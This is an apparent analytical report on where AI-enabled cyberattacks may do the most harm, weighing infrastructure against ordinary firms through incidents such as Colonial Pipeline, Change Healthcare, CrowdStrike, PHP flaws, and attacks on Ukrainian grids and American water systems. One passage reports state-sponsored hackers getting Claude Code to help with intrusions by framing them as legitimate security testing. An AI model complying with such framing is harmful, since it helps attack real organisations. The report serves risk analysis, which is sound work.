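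Shared code can also delay repairs. Murphy and Stone describe Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used library for secure communication. The fix was simple, and users of the affected browsers and web servers could install it quickly. But many other products had those web servers built in, and their owners had to wait for each manufacturer to rebuild and test its own update. This took weeks, or never happened if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

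A patch can help attackers find related flaws. In 2025 Microsoft patched a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing software, and within days Chinese state hackers were exploiting a similar flaw that had no patch. Murphy and Stone expect AI to speed up this kind of search.

A small firm can reduce its risk by moving to a large supplier with better security, but if thousands of firms choose the same supplier, they replace many separate risks with one shared risk. Power companies and hospitals also buy widely used software, so an attack on a shared supplier could harm infrastructure as well as ordinary firms.

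### Whether economies can absorb the losses

Someone could accept all of this and still think infrastructure is the main danger. Banks and shops lose money to card fraud every day and recover it through fees and prices, without any crisis. A loss of $50 billion a year, the invented figure used earlier for attacks on ordinary firms, is less than 0.05 per cent of world output. Such losses would not stop basic services, as a long blackout would. Murphy and Stone acknowledge that an occasional breach may even cost a single firm less than preventing it.

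They reply that firms could not adapt quickly if attacks rose sharply in many industries at once. Security specialists are already scarce, and firms that waited until after an attack to hire them would compete for the same few people. Money alone would not solve the problem, because rebuilding old systems can take years. Equifax had been trying to modernise its security for two years when attackers got in. Much of the harm also falls on people who had no say in a firm's security, such as customers whose stolen details criminals use for identity theft.

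Another weakness of the comparison with fraud is that banks usually refund victims of card fraud and spread the cost over all their customers, while an uninsured small firm bears the cost of a ransomware attack alone. Surnow warns that this could bankrupt a small company.

This reply is strongest if attacks increase suddenly. Over ten years, employers could train more specialists and insurers could spread more of the cost. Murphy and Stone give good reasons to expect several years of high losses, but they do not try to show that those losses would exceed the cost of a severe attack on infrastructure.

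### What the case depends on

A rising number of separate attacks can be the main danger only if a shortage of skilled labour is the main limit on criminals now. If laundering money or bargaining with victims limits them more, cheaper hacking will add fewer attacks. Payments must also stay large enough to make attacks profitable. Verizon found that the median ransom fell from $150,000 to $139,875 in a year, but in the worked example the expected payment could fall by 90%, from $1,000 to $100, before the cheap attempt stopped being profitable.

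The case also requires weakly defended firms to stay that way for years, even though automatic updates can protect a firm that makes no effort. People capable of severe attacks on infrastructure must mostly continue to hold back, and the losses across ordinary firms must exceed the expected cost of those severe attacks. A million extra successful attacks a year, at an average loss of $50,000, would cost $50 billion a year.

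A single attacker could cause great harm without a million separate intrusions by exploiting a flaw in software that thousands of firms share. The attacker would have to be able and willing to do this before most of the firms had patched the flaw, and the damage would have to be slow or expensive to repair.

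## The views that reject the choice

Critics reject two assumptions behind the question of where AI-enabled attacks will do the most harm: that infrastructure and ordinary firms are separate targets, and that attacks on at least one of them will do very great damage.

The objection to the first view is that power companies and shops run the same software, buy from the same suppliers and make the same mistakes with passwords, so an attack on one kind of target often harms the other. Four incidents since 2021 help test this objection.

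### Ransomware that stopped fuel and medical payments

Colonial Pipeline carries about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. In May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide got into its office network with the password to an old remote-access account that had no second login check. The group stole data, locked computers and demanded money. Investigators found no sign that it had reached the machinery that moves the fuel. Colonial chose to shut down the pipeline because it could not tell how far the attackers had got, and restarted it five days later. Meanwhile, panicking drivers emptied petrol stations across the South-East. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and the Justice Department later recovered about half of it.

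A fuel pipeline is critical infrastructure on any definition, but DarkSide's methods would have worked just as well on an accounting firm. If the Colonial Pipeline attack counts as an attack on infrastructure, criminals can stop a basic service without knowing anything about operational technology, and AI would not need to master physical equipment to do the same, contrary to the infrastructure view. However, the pipeline restarted within a week because nobody had damaged it, so the harm fell far short of the lasting harm that view predicts.

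Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, handles about 15 billion transactions a year, passing claims and payments between American insurers, hospitals and pharmacies. In February 2024 criminals used stolen login details to get in, again through a remote-access system that required no second proof of identity, and released ransomware nine days later. UnitedHealth paid $22 million and still needed months to restore everything. Many clinics could not bill, and UnitedHealth advanced them about $9 billion. In a survey by the American Hospital Association, 94 per cent of hospitals reported financial damage and 74 per cent reported effects on patient care. The attackers also took data on about 190 million people. UnitedHealth put its costs for the year at about $3 billion.

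The attack on Change Healthcare harmed both critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Hospitals and payments are critical infrastructure, and the losses fell on thousands of businesses, many of them small. A plan to protect only a list of hospitals would not have covered Change, and a count of victims might have included only that one firm. The attack also shows a gap in the argument that criminals who want money will mostly hurt ordinary firms. A company that a whole industry can't do without is an attractive target for extortion, so criminals can disable infrastructure without wanting to harm the public.

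### Shared software: CrowdStrike and PHP

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices had crashed, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed procedures, and emergency call centres in several American states lost service. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

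The outage was an accident, so it is not evidence of how often attackers could do the same. But it shows how much damage one trusted product can do. The losses were more than half the estimated cost of NotPetya, even though nobody was trying to cause harm and the supplier was helping with repairs. An attacker who controlled such an update could also have wiped the data. The losses were widely spread but included interruptions to basic services, so a defender could not have prevented one kind of harm without dealing with the other.

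The PHP flaws that became public in October 2026 looked like an opportunity to do this on purpose. PHP is a free programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites. According to ABC News' *What to know about the AI-detected security hole* (2026), its security team had known of the two flaws since at least 2024, but saw no practical way to exploit them and let the repair stall. In 2026 researchers at the security company Calif found a way with the help of AI. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played a key role.

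The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, released patches on 21 October. *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* (McHugh and Burrows, 2026) reported that the FBI advised operators to take their websites offline if they could not update at once. Some government services in Britain, Finland and Japan were unavailable for a time, and Japanese banks and airlines suspended services. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw tens of thousands of attempted attacks in the first 45 minutes and millions by the next day, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen an attack succeed.

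Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, gives two reasons why the feared wave of attacks did not follow. The largest web hosts had received the patches before the public announcement, and few people leaked the details. The flaws were also hard to exploit, which he attributes to luck. Attackers usually had to adapt an exploit to each kind of target, although one research team built a working version in less than a day.

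The known successful attacks were few and selective. The security company GreyNoise had counted six by 29 October (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*). Another company, Dream, attributed a campaign to a Chinese group that seemed to have used AI models including DeepSeek and Kimi. The attackers narrowed a list of about 19,000 firewalls reachable over the internet to 240, and broke into 24. They only left a way back in on 22 of those, and concentrated on the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

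In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the security industry had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins cannot show whether it did, because early patches and website closures also reduced the number of possible victims. Many websites remain unpatched, and *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported a related flaw on 23 November.

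The flaws in PHP put both shops and government departments at risk, so they belonged to neither category. Dream's attackers used them for what looks like espionage against a government target. Much of the visible disruption came from precautions, which a count of successful attacks would leave out.

### Where the distinction still matters

The four incidents support the overlap objection for attacks on office systems, websites and shared suppliers. A second login check would have helped Colonial as much as it would help a small manufacturer, and a patched version of PHP protects every site that installs it. Defences like these can be adopted without deciding which kind of target matters more.

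But none of the four damaged a machine, and the most severe scenarios for power and water involve ruined equipment. Better passwords at an accountancy practice do nothing to prevent that damage, and the practice is no safer when engineers learn to run a particular substation by hand. The choice between infrastructure and the wider economy therefore still matters for spending that can protect only one of them.

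### The argument from past damage

Other critics doubt that either kind of attack will be catastrophic. John Halstead, one of the two researchers behind GovAI's study of worms, said in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* (2025) that his team agreed with "the more cyber-chill takes", partly because cyberattacks had done so little damage relative to the world economy. Even the $10 billion lost to NotPetya, potentially the most expensive attack in history, was about 0.01 per cent of a year's world output. He said most of the other very large attacks cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

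The record of past attacks makes forecasts of sudden ruin look less plausible. Attackers have had decades to exploit badly protected networks, yet the total losses have barely affected the world economy. The Change Healthcare attack cost UnitedHealth alone about $3 billion, which is above Halstead's range for other large attacks but still far from a catastrophe.

The record is much less informative about rare events. Suppose that the chance of a $100 billion attack had been 5 per cent in every one of the past thirty years. The probability of seeing none would be

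0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21,

or about one in five. Thirty years without such an attack is therefore weak evidence against an expected annual loss of $5 billion from this source alone (0.05 × $100 billion). The calculation also assumes that the probability stays the same from year to year, which is the very thing in dispute when attackers acquire a new tool. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, made a related point to Transformer: nobody has past data on a new technology used in new ways, so people may feel safer than they are.

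Halstead's second argument was about AI's abilities. Attacks on the most important infrastructure involve many different tasks in unfamiliar surroundings, and he thought an AI that could break into the most secure systems would be "very close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most kinds of work). This argument has held up less well than the one about damage, because AI models have since completed AISI's tests on simulated networks, including the one with industrial equipment. A real, well-defended power station is still harder to attack than those networks, but AI models are much closer to being able to do it than they were in 2025.

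Halstead is more concerned in a 2026 study of worms, written with Luca Righetti. They conclude that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite exploits, the extra damage from worms that destroy data would plausibly run to billions of dollars a year. Extra damage of $3 billion a year, for example, would equal another NotPetya about every three years. The estimate covers one type of attack and depends on a condition that may not come true, so it does not show that Halstead has abandoned his general view. It is also far below the losses in the most severe infrastructure scenarios. Still, anyone who accepts it cannot use past damage as a guide to the damage after elite exploits become common.

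### Schneier's dangerous interval

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, also spoke to Transformer in 2025, and said of AI's effect on cyber risk, "I'm not worried." He argued that attackers and defenders can both use AI to find flaws, but when defenders find one they fix it, and no attacker can use it again. Within ten years, he said, programmers' tools might remove most flaws before a product goes on sale. But he called the period before then "kind of scary", and in October 2025 he and two co-authors described their forecasts as speculation in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier, Adkins and Evron, 2025).

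When Schneier gave the interview, an AI model told to break into a network usually did badly. Mythos changed that, and he became more worried about the near future but kept his long-run forecast. In April, two weeks after the announcement, Schneier and Barath Raghavan wrote in *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) that they expected the advantage to go to "the defense eventually, probably", perhaps after a few years of constant hacks. By May, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), Schneier was warning of a "much more dangerous, and more volatile" world, because finding and exploiting a flaw seemed easier than finding and fixing it. He still thought defenders would come out ahead, and noted that Mozilla had used Mythos to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser and had fixed them.

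Schneier (2026) took September's record number of patches as a sign that AI was helping defenders more than attackers. He predicted that the number of newly found flaws would keep rising and then fall as AI models ran out of flaws to find, though he did not know how soon. He also warned that AI can work out an exploit from a patch, which leaves users almost no time to install the patch.

Schneier's forecast is mostly about timing, and it sets no upper limit on the damage attackers could do before defenders catch up. He and Raghavan expect defenders to do best with phones, browsers and large internet services, which are easy to update, and are less hopeful about electrical transformers, industrial equipment and old banking and airline systems. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier says the advantage to defenders is clearest for newly written programs and less simple for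 existing ones. Someone who worries about the power grid could agree with nearly all of this.

### Why the danger might rise before it falls

A simple model in Chauvin's *Vulnerabilities and exploits* helps to explain why AI might favour attackers first and defenders later. In the model, attackers can use only the flaws that they have found and defenders have not. Software contains so many flaws that in the past the two sides, each searching only a small part of it, rarely found the same ones, so nearly everything an attacker found stayed useful. If AI lets both sides search thoroughly, they will find mostly the same flaws, and defenders can remove them. Chauvin expects a bumpy transition in 2026 and 2027.

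The model can be written as a formula. Let a program contain *N* serious flaws, let each side independently find a share *s* of them, and let a particular victim install a share *p* of the resulting patches. The number of flaws an attacker can use against that victim is

*N* × *s* × (1 − *s* × *p*).

With 1,000 flaws, this gives:

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable against a victim that installs every patch | Usable against a victim that installs half |
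|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 20 | 20 |
| 50 per cent | 250 | 375 |
| 99 per cent | 10 | 500 |

In the model, the danger to a victim that installs every patch rises steeply and then almost disappears, much as Schneier expects, but the danger to one that installs half of them never falls. The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out delays, new flaws in new code, and the chance that attackers and defenders with similar AI models will find the same flaws early on, which would help defenders. Still, it shows why a forecast that is right about software in general can be wrong about a water company or a small manufacturer.

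### Wide searches and slow repairs

People who think that attackers have the advantage stress that attackers can search for weaknesses faster than defenders can repair them. The Center for AI Safety quotes an article in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, which describes attackers scanning thousands of systems at once for the same weakness while defenders repair "one device at a time". The Center concluded in August 2026 that the balance favoured attackers, weeks before Schneier judged that AI was helping defenders more. They disagree partly because Schneier counted patches that software makers had released, which protect systems only after someone installs them.

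The PHP campaign that Dream described shows how a wide search works. The attackers did not need any particular firewall to be vulnerable, so they could start with 19,000 and keep whichever ones they could break into, while each owner had to protect their own. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, adds that powerful AI may cost too much for defenders to run on all their systems, while attackers can afford to run it on a few chosen parts.

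This argument is weaker for software that can be fixed centrally, as the preparations for the PHP patch show. A large web host can repair the software for many customers at once. Mozilla can search Firefox once for all its users, so the search takes little effort per user. Defenders have to work one device at a time mainly where equipment is old or unusual, or where nobody is responsible for updating it.

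Moving fast is also risky for defenders because, as CNAS points out, they can tolerate AI's mistakes less easily than attackers can. A defender who lets AI write and install patches without careful testing could cause an outage like CrowdStrike's. A power company has even more reason to test an update slowly, but an attacker may use the published patch to work out an exploit in the meantime.

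## What cyberattacks on power, water and government have done so far

Hackers have cut off electricity several times, but usually only for hours. Attacks on water systems have mostly forced staff to run equipment by hand. The longest disruption on record hit a government's office systems, and the attackers were criminals who wanted money.

### Blackouts in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, Russian military hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. They had spent at least six months inside the companies' networks, learning how the operators worked. Engineers restored power within six hours by driving to the substations and switching the equipment back on by hand. The control systems took much longer to repair, and staff were still running parts of the grid manually months later.

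The hackers struck again on 17 December 2016, at a substation near Kyiv, and cut about a fifth of the city's electricity for a little over an hour. Engineers again restored it manually. Dragos, a company that secures industrial systems, later concluded that the attackers had also tried to disable devices that protect the grid from electrical faults, so that restoring the power might damage equipment. This part of the attack failed because of a mistake in their code.

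AI played no part in either blackout, since both happened years before language models could write useful code. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over the attacks on Ukraine's grid and over NotPetya, a worm that spread through ordinary firms. NotPetya caused the most expensive damage of any of the group's attacks.

### Poland and Venezuela

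On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Nobody lost electricity or heat. The attackers damaged control equipment at the wind and solar farms and cut their links to the grid operator, but the farms kept generating. At the heating plant, security software blocked a program that would have erased data on its computers. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, judged that the grid would have stayed stable even without the farms' output.

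Investigators disagree about which Russian agency was responsible. CERT Polska pointed to a group linked to the FSB, Russia's security service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos suspected the GRU hackers behind the Ukrainian blackouts. CERT Polska also suspected that a language model had written part of the data-wiping program used against the manufacturer. If so, AI saved the attackers some routine programming, but there is no public evidence that it helped them with the energy equipment.

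The United States appears to have used the same kind of weapon. Much of Caracas lost power on 3 January 2026 as American forces flew in to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. *The New York Times* later reported, citing American officials, that a cyberattack had caused the blackout. Most residents were without power for a few minutes, but some districts near the base where Maduro was staying were without it for up to 36 hours. American forces also bombed sites around the city that night, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the longer outage came from hacking, or what engineers had to repair. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the military had used Anthropic's Claude in the raid, but nobody has publicly linked AI to the blackout. In Sulmeyer's terms this was a tactical attack, because it supported a single raid.

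### A British generator and American water systems

In July 2026 a cyberattack shut down a small British electricity generator for four days. The *Telegraph* blamed hackers linked to Iran, and The National's *UK energy alert issued after Iranian cyber attack on power plant* (2026) identifies the suspects as CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The British government has not publicly blamed Iran, according to Envirotec's *Iran-linked cyber attack reportedly shuts UK energy generator for four days* (2026). The energy minister, Michael Shanks, said that "nobody lost power" and called the generator "tiny". Sabin reported that in late August outsiders still did not know what kind of plant it was or which devices the hackers had reached. Officials have said little about how the operator restarted the generator, and no public evidence shows that the attackers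 used AI.

The same month, attackers targeted more than 100 water and wastewater systems in at least 12 American states. That count comes from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), as reported in SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). Minnesota had the most known cases, with 36, and Michigan had nine, according to CSIS figures in Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026).

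The attackers targeted programmable logic controllers (small industrial computers that run pumps and valves) that utilities had left reachable from the internet. On 30 July, CISA (2026) reported that the attacks had locked operators out of some controllers and led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. Some facilities lost water pressure or flooded, but officials had no evidence that drinking water had become unsafe, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*. The official figures are for utilities, not people, so the number of residents affected is unclear.

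Most of the recovery was local. Casey (2026), in *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks*, reported that all nine systems in Michigan kept running safely while their own operators fixed the problems. Stengle and Tucker (2026), in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*, reported that the town relied on water stored in its tower after the hackers shut down the plant. By 30 July, within days of the first reports, no community in Minnesota was asking residents to change how they used water.

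CyberAv3ngers claimed responsibility, though CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* notes that Iranian groups publicise their attacks heavily and sometimes exaggerate the effects. American intelligence agencies blamed the Revolutionary Guard for the Minnesota attacks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026). But the government had not officially named a culprit by 12 August, when OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) appeared.

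The group had done something similar without any known help from AI. In November 2023 it began breaking into Israeli-made controllers in several American states and leaving an anti-Israel message on them, according to an advisory from IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre. In April 2026, more than three months before the Minnesota attacks, the US Environmental Protection Agency warned that hackers affiliated with Iran were disrupting equipment at some water systems (EPA, 2026).

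### What the August warning claims about AI

Some accounts of the water attacks suggest that the hackers used AI. The Center for AI Safety, for example, wrote that Iranian hackers "are suspected of using AI" against American and British infrastructure. The Center relied partly on the 19 August notice about AI-generated scripts, but that notice, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026), makes a narrower claim.

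The attackers had disguised the scripts as monitoring software and were using them against Siemens controllers in the United States, reading data from the controllers and in some cases altering it. The scripts drew on public information about the controllers and exploited known flaws. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. The agencies named neither the attackers nor any victims, and did not report that the scripts had interrupted any service. They said that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write such tools, but gave no measurement of the reduction and did not explain how they knew that AI had written the scripts.

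The August notice does not mention the July water attacks. CISA's notice of 30 July mentions neither AI nor Iran, and it refers to Rockwell controllers, not Siemens ones. The same attackers may still have run both campaigns, since the August notice says that attackers were also targeting other makes. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks told Sabin that he had medium confidence that one group was behind the American and British attacks. There is no public evidence that AI helped with the July water attacks, but the fact that CISA did not mention AI does not prove that the attackers worked without it.

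The hackers who attacked water systems may not have needed AI. Akoto (2026), in *Iranian hackers and America's Achilles heel on water*, identifies factory-default passwords as the weak point, and an attacker who can log in with a published password has little use for an AI model that finds zero-days.

Researchers have better evidence of AI's role in an attack on a Mexican water utility in January 2026. According to Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign*, the attackers used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to automate much of the intrusion. They got into the office network, where Claude identified a device that connected to the industrial equipment, but failed to break into the operational technology. Dragos was struck by how quickly the AI adapted to an unfamiliar industrial system. But GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so the failure is weak evidence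 of what the models of December 2026 could do.

### Why many small utilities may now be worth attacking

The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and roughly nine in ten serve 10,000 people or fewer. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that AI makes it worthwhile to attack many small wastewater plants in parallel, and its argument also applies to these water systems.

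The July campaign supports part of this argument. Attacks on a hundred utilities in a month were enough to draw national news coverage and a federal response, although no single town mattered much. But the attackers reached that many by targeting controllers that anyone on the internet could find, so the campaign also suggests that weak security can make small utilities worth attacking even without AI. AI would matter more once utilities disconnected those controllers from the internet, because each remaining target would take more work to attack.

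The total harm from such attacks is easy to overestimate. A hundred systems are about 0.2 per cent of the national total, and if each served 10,000 people, together they would serve a million, or about 0.3 per cent of the population. Small water systems are also mostly separate, so a failure in one town does not spread to the next as it can on a power grid. An attacker would need to disable about ten times as many systems of that size to cut off ten times as many people.

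Attackers who want attention may not care about this limit. Alex Orleans of the security company Sublime Security told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Iran seemed less interested in destroying things than in frightening Americans and turning them against the war. Many brief failures in ordinary towns could achieve that quite well.

According to the August notice, the sectors the attackers were targeting most included manufacturing, food and commercial buildings as well as energy and water, so utilities were not the only targets. A biscuit factory may use the same controllers as a water plant, and may have left them just as exposed.

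### Attacks on governments

In April 2022 the criminal group Conti broke into Costa Rica's finance ministry and locked its computers with ransomware. It attacked nearly 30 public bodies and demanded $10 million, later $20 million. The government refused to pay. Officials had to process taxes and customs by other means, often on paper, which delayed imports and exports. In May the new president, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency. The main tax systems came back in June, after about two months.

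On 31 May a second group, Hive, attacked the public health service, which shut down its digital records and had to reschedule tens of thousands of appointments. Staff restored services in stages, with help from foreign governments and Microsoft. The attackers had no help from modern chatbots, since OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until that November.

Costa Rica has about five million people, and most of them deal with the tax or health authorities. The attacks there disrupted basic services for far longer than any of the blackouts in Ukraine, although the criminals never touched industrial equipment.

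Confirmed uses of AI against governments have mostly been for spying. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got the model to comply by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in perhaps four to six times in each intrusion. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude's results sometimes included passwords that did not work or supposed secrets that were already public, so the operators had to check them. Anthropic closed the accounts and told the victims. It reported no interruption to public services.

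In August 2026 the US government said it had discovered attacks on the Justice Department, the Federal Reserve, NASA and the Senate. It did not say whether the attackers had used AI, according to the Center for AI Safety. The same month, Bloomberg reported that state-sponsored Chinese hackers who used AI could launch more than twice as many attacks as before. The Taiwanese researchers behind that finding said the hackers mostly used DeepSeek, a Chinese model that was cheap and seldom refused their requests, though some had also used Claude Code and ChatGPT. Twice as many attacks may not do twice as much harm, because many of the extra attempts may fail and others may steal files the hackers already have.

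### Access saved for a later war

In late 2022 Microsoft detected an intrusion into a water system in Guam, an American island in the western Pacific with large military bases. American intelligence agencies later determined that China had orchestrated it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A small island's water utility holds few secrets worth stealing, but the bases depend on such services.

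Prepositioning means gaining access to a system now in order to disrupt it in a later conflict. A Chinese group that Microsoft named Volt Typhoon specialises in it. In February 2024, American agencies and their foreign partners warned that the group had broken into the office networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies thought it was positioning itself to cross into operational technology and disrupt services in a crisis. They based this partly on its choice of targets, many of which had little value for ordinary spying.

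The group was hard to notice because it mostly used stolen passwords and tools already on its victims' computers. It spent more than 300 days inside the network of a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, before the utility removed it with help from the FBI and Dragos. No customers lost service. Nobody has shown that the group used AI in these intrusions.

China officially denies responsibility for Volt Typhoon, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. If the Americans at the meeting understood them correctly, China was already using its access as a warning, which is some evidence for the coercion argument that Buchanan doubts.

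Prepositioning also makes past damage a poor measure of the danger. Volt Typhoon has caused almost no damage, yet defenders cannot be sure they have found all its footholds.

### Difficulty, restraint or luck

The power cuts known to have been caused by cyberattacks are small compared with those caused by bad weather. The 2015 attack in Ukraine cut off 225,000 customers for up to six hours, a loss of at most 1.35 million customer-hours. In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas cut power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses. If each had lost power for one day, the total would have been 108 million customer-hours, or 80 times as many.

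Severe cyberattacks on infrastructure may be hard to carry out. The best evidence comes from Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, because Russia has been willing to destroy the country's power supply. CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* reports that physical strikes on the energy system brought the grid close to collapse. Russian hackers also kept attacking the grid, and the security company Mandiant linked them to an outage in October 2022, but they did no comparable damage. Restraint can't explain the difference, though Russia may have put less effort into hacking because it had missiles, and Ukraine's engineers had years of practice running the grid by hand. A utility with few staff and no manual controls would recover more slowly.

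Restraint better explains why China has not used the access that Volt Typhoon gained. Deterrence may be enough to explain this while China and the United States are at peace, but it could fail in a war over Taiwan. Iran's motives are less clear. Orleans thought that it mainly wanted psychological effects, but its hackers may have done as much damage as they could. They have since become more aggressive. On 4 December, *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) reported that CyberAv3ngers had begun a new campaign against water and energy companies in the United States and Britain. According to the security company Palo Alto Networks, the group had moved from defacing monitoring computers to sabotaging computers used for safety.

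In at least one attack, near Kyiv in 2016, a lucky coding mistake may have saved the equipment. The Minnesota town's water tower, by contrast, worked as intended, since engineers build such towers partly to keep water flowing when the pumps stop. SecureWorld's *Coordinated Cyberattack Taps into Minnesota's Water Systems* still describes the state's margin as narrow, because it also depended on operators reacting quickly.

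These explanations lead to different forecasts. If the damage has been small because attacks are difficult, AI could supply the missing skill and make the past a bad guide. If it has been small because attackers have held back, the danger depends more on whether a war starts or a less cautious group gains the same access. If luck has played a large part, the number of attempts matters. Suppose that each serious attack on a grid has a 5 per cent chance of doing lasting damage, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of five attacks does lasting damage is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. With fifty attacks it is about 92 per cent, even if AI has made none of them more skilful.

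## Whether AI could make a $100 billion blackout possible

The blackouts that hackers have caused so far were small and short. In GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (July 2026), Matthew van der Merwe estimates that an AI-enabled attack on the American grid would have to cause a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week to do $100 billion of economic damage. That is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any cyberattack on a grid has caused.

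### What the estimate assumes

The size of a blackout can be measured in person-days, where one person-day is one person without electricity for a day:

100 million people × 7 days = 700 million person-days

$100 billion ÷ 700 million ≈ $143 per person-day

The United States produces about $90,000 per person each year, or roughly $250 a day, so the estimate implies that a blackout costs a little under 60 per cent of normal output. This seems reasonable because some firms have generators and can postpone some work, while others lose stock as well as sales.

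Two other figures suggest a similar cost. The security company Dragos and the consultancy Brattle Group estimate that a blackout affecting 100,000 customers would do nearly $39 million of damage a day, according to Energy Central's *Grid-scale battery energy storage systems face heightened risk of cyberattack*. That is about $390 per customer, or roughly $195 per person, since the United States has about two people for every electricity customer. The accidental blackout of August 2003 cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, at an estimated cost of $4 billion to $10 billion. If the average person was without power for a day, that is $80 to $200 per person per day, before adjusting for inflation.

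The comparison with past attacks is also sound. The 2015 attack in Ukraine caused at most 1.35 million customer-hours of lost power, or about 56,000 customer-days. Counting each customer as one person, 700 million person-days is about 12,400 times that. If each customer was a household of 2.5 people, the ratio falls to about 5,000. But some outages lasted only an hour, according to the encyclopedia article *2015 Ukraine power grid hack*, which would raise the ratio again.

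### The Lloyd's scenario

Eleven years earlier, *Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the London insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, had described an attack of about this size. In its fictional scenario, an unidentified group hires hackers to plant malicious software in the control rooms of power stations in the north-eastern United States. The software lies dormant for months. Then, one day in July, it makes 50 generators overload and burn out, and 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC, lose power.

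Engineers restore power to about half the area within three days, but parts of New York City wait up to two weeks, partly because power companies are afraid to reconnect undamaged generators before they know what destroyed the others. Investigators take a year to understand the attack and never identify who was behind it.

Lloyd's calculated the cost of three versions. The person-days below come from multiplying the average outage by 93 million people.

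| Version | Generators damaged | Average days without power | Person-days | Lost business sales | Lost output over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 50 | 3.78 | 352 million | $61 billion | $243 billion |
| Middle | 50 | 8.08 | 751 million | $130 billion | $544 billion |
| Most severe | 100 | 13.83 | 1,286 million | $223 billion | $1,024 billion |

Lost sales come to about $173 per person-day in every version. At that rate, $100 billion of damage would take about 580 million person-days. Adjusting for inflation since 2015 lowers that to perhaps 430 million, which is fairly close to van der Merwe's figure.

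The five-year losses are much higher, at about $690 to $800 per person-day. At $690, cutting off 100 million people for a day and a half would cause just over $100 billion of damage. However, the same rate would put the cost of the 2003 blackout at about $35 billion, several times the estimates made for it. Those estimates may leave out some slow effects, but the five-year rate still looks too high for a short blackout. It may suit a long one better, since backup generators would run out of fuel and factories elsewhere would run out of parts.

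Lloyd's also expected looting and social unrest by the second week. In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) argues from the experience of hurricanes that past blackouts had milder effects than people fear from a cyberattack. He also considers an attack on this scale extremely difficult to carry out.

Lloyd's called its scenario improbable but judged it likely enough that insurers should be prepared for it, since a common standard requires them to be able to survive a loss expected once in 200 years. At exactly that rate, the mildest version would cost an average of about $1.2 billion a year ($243 billion ÷ 200). Lloyd's judged the likelihood before modern AI existed, and there is no record of similar attacks to check its judgement against.

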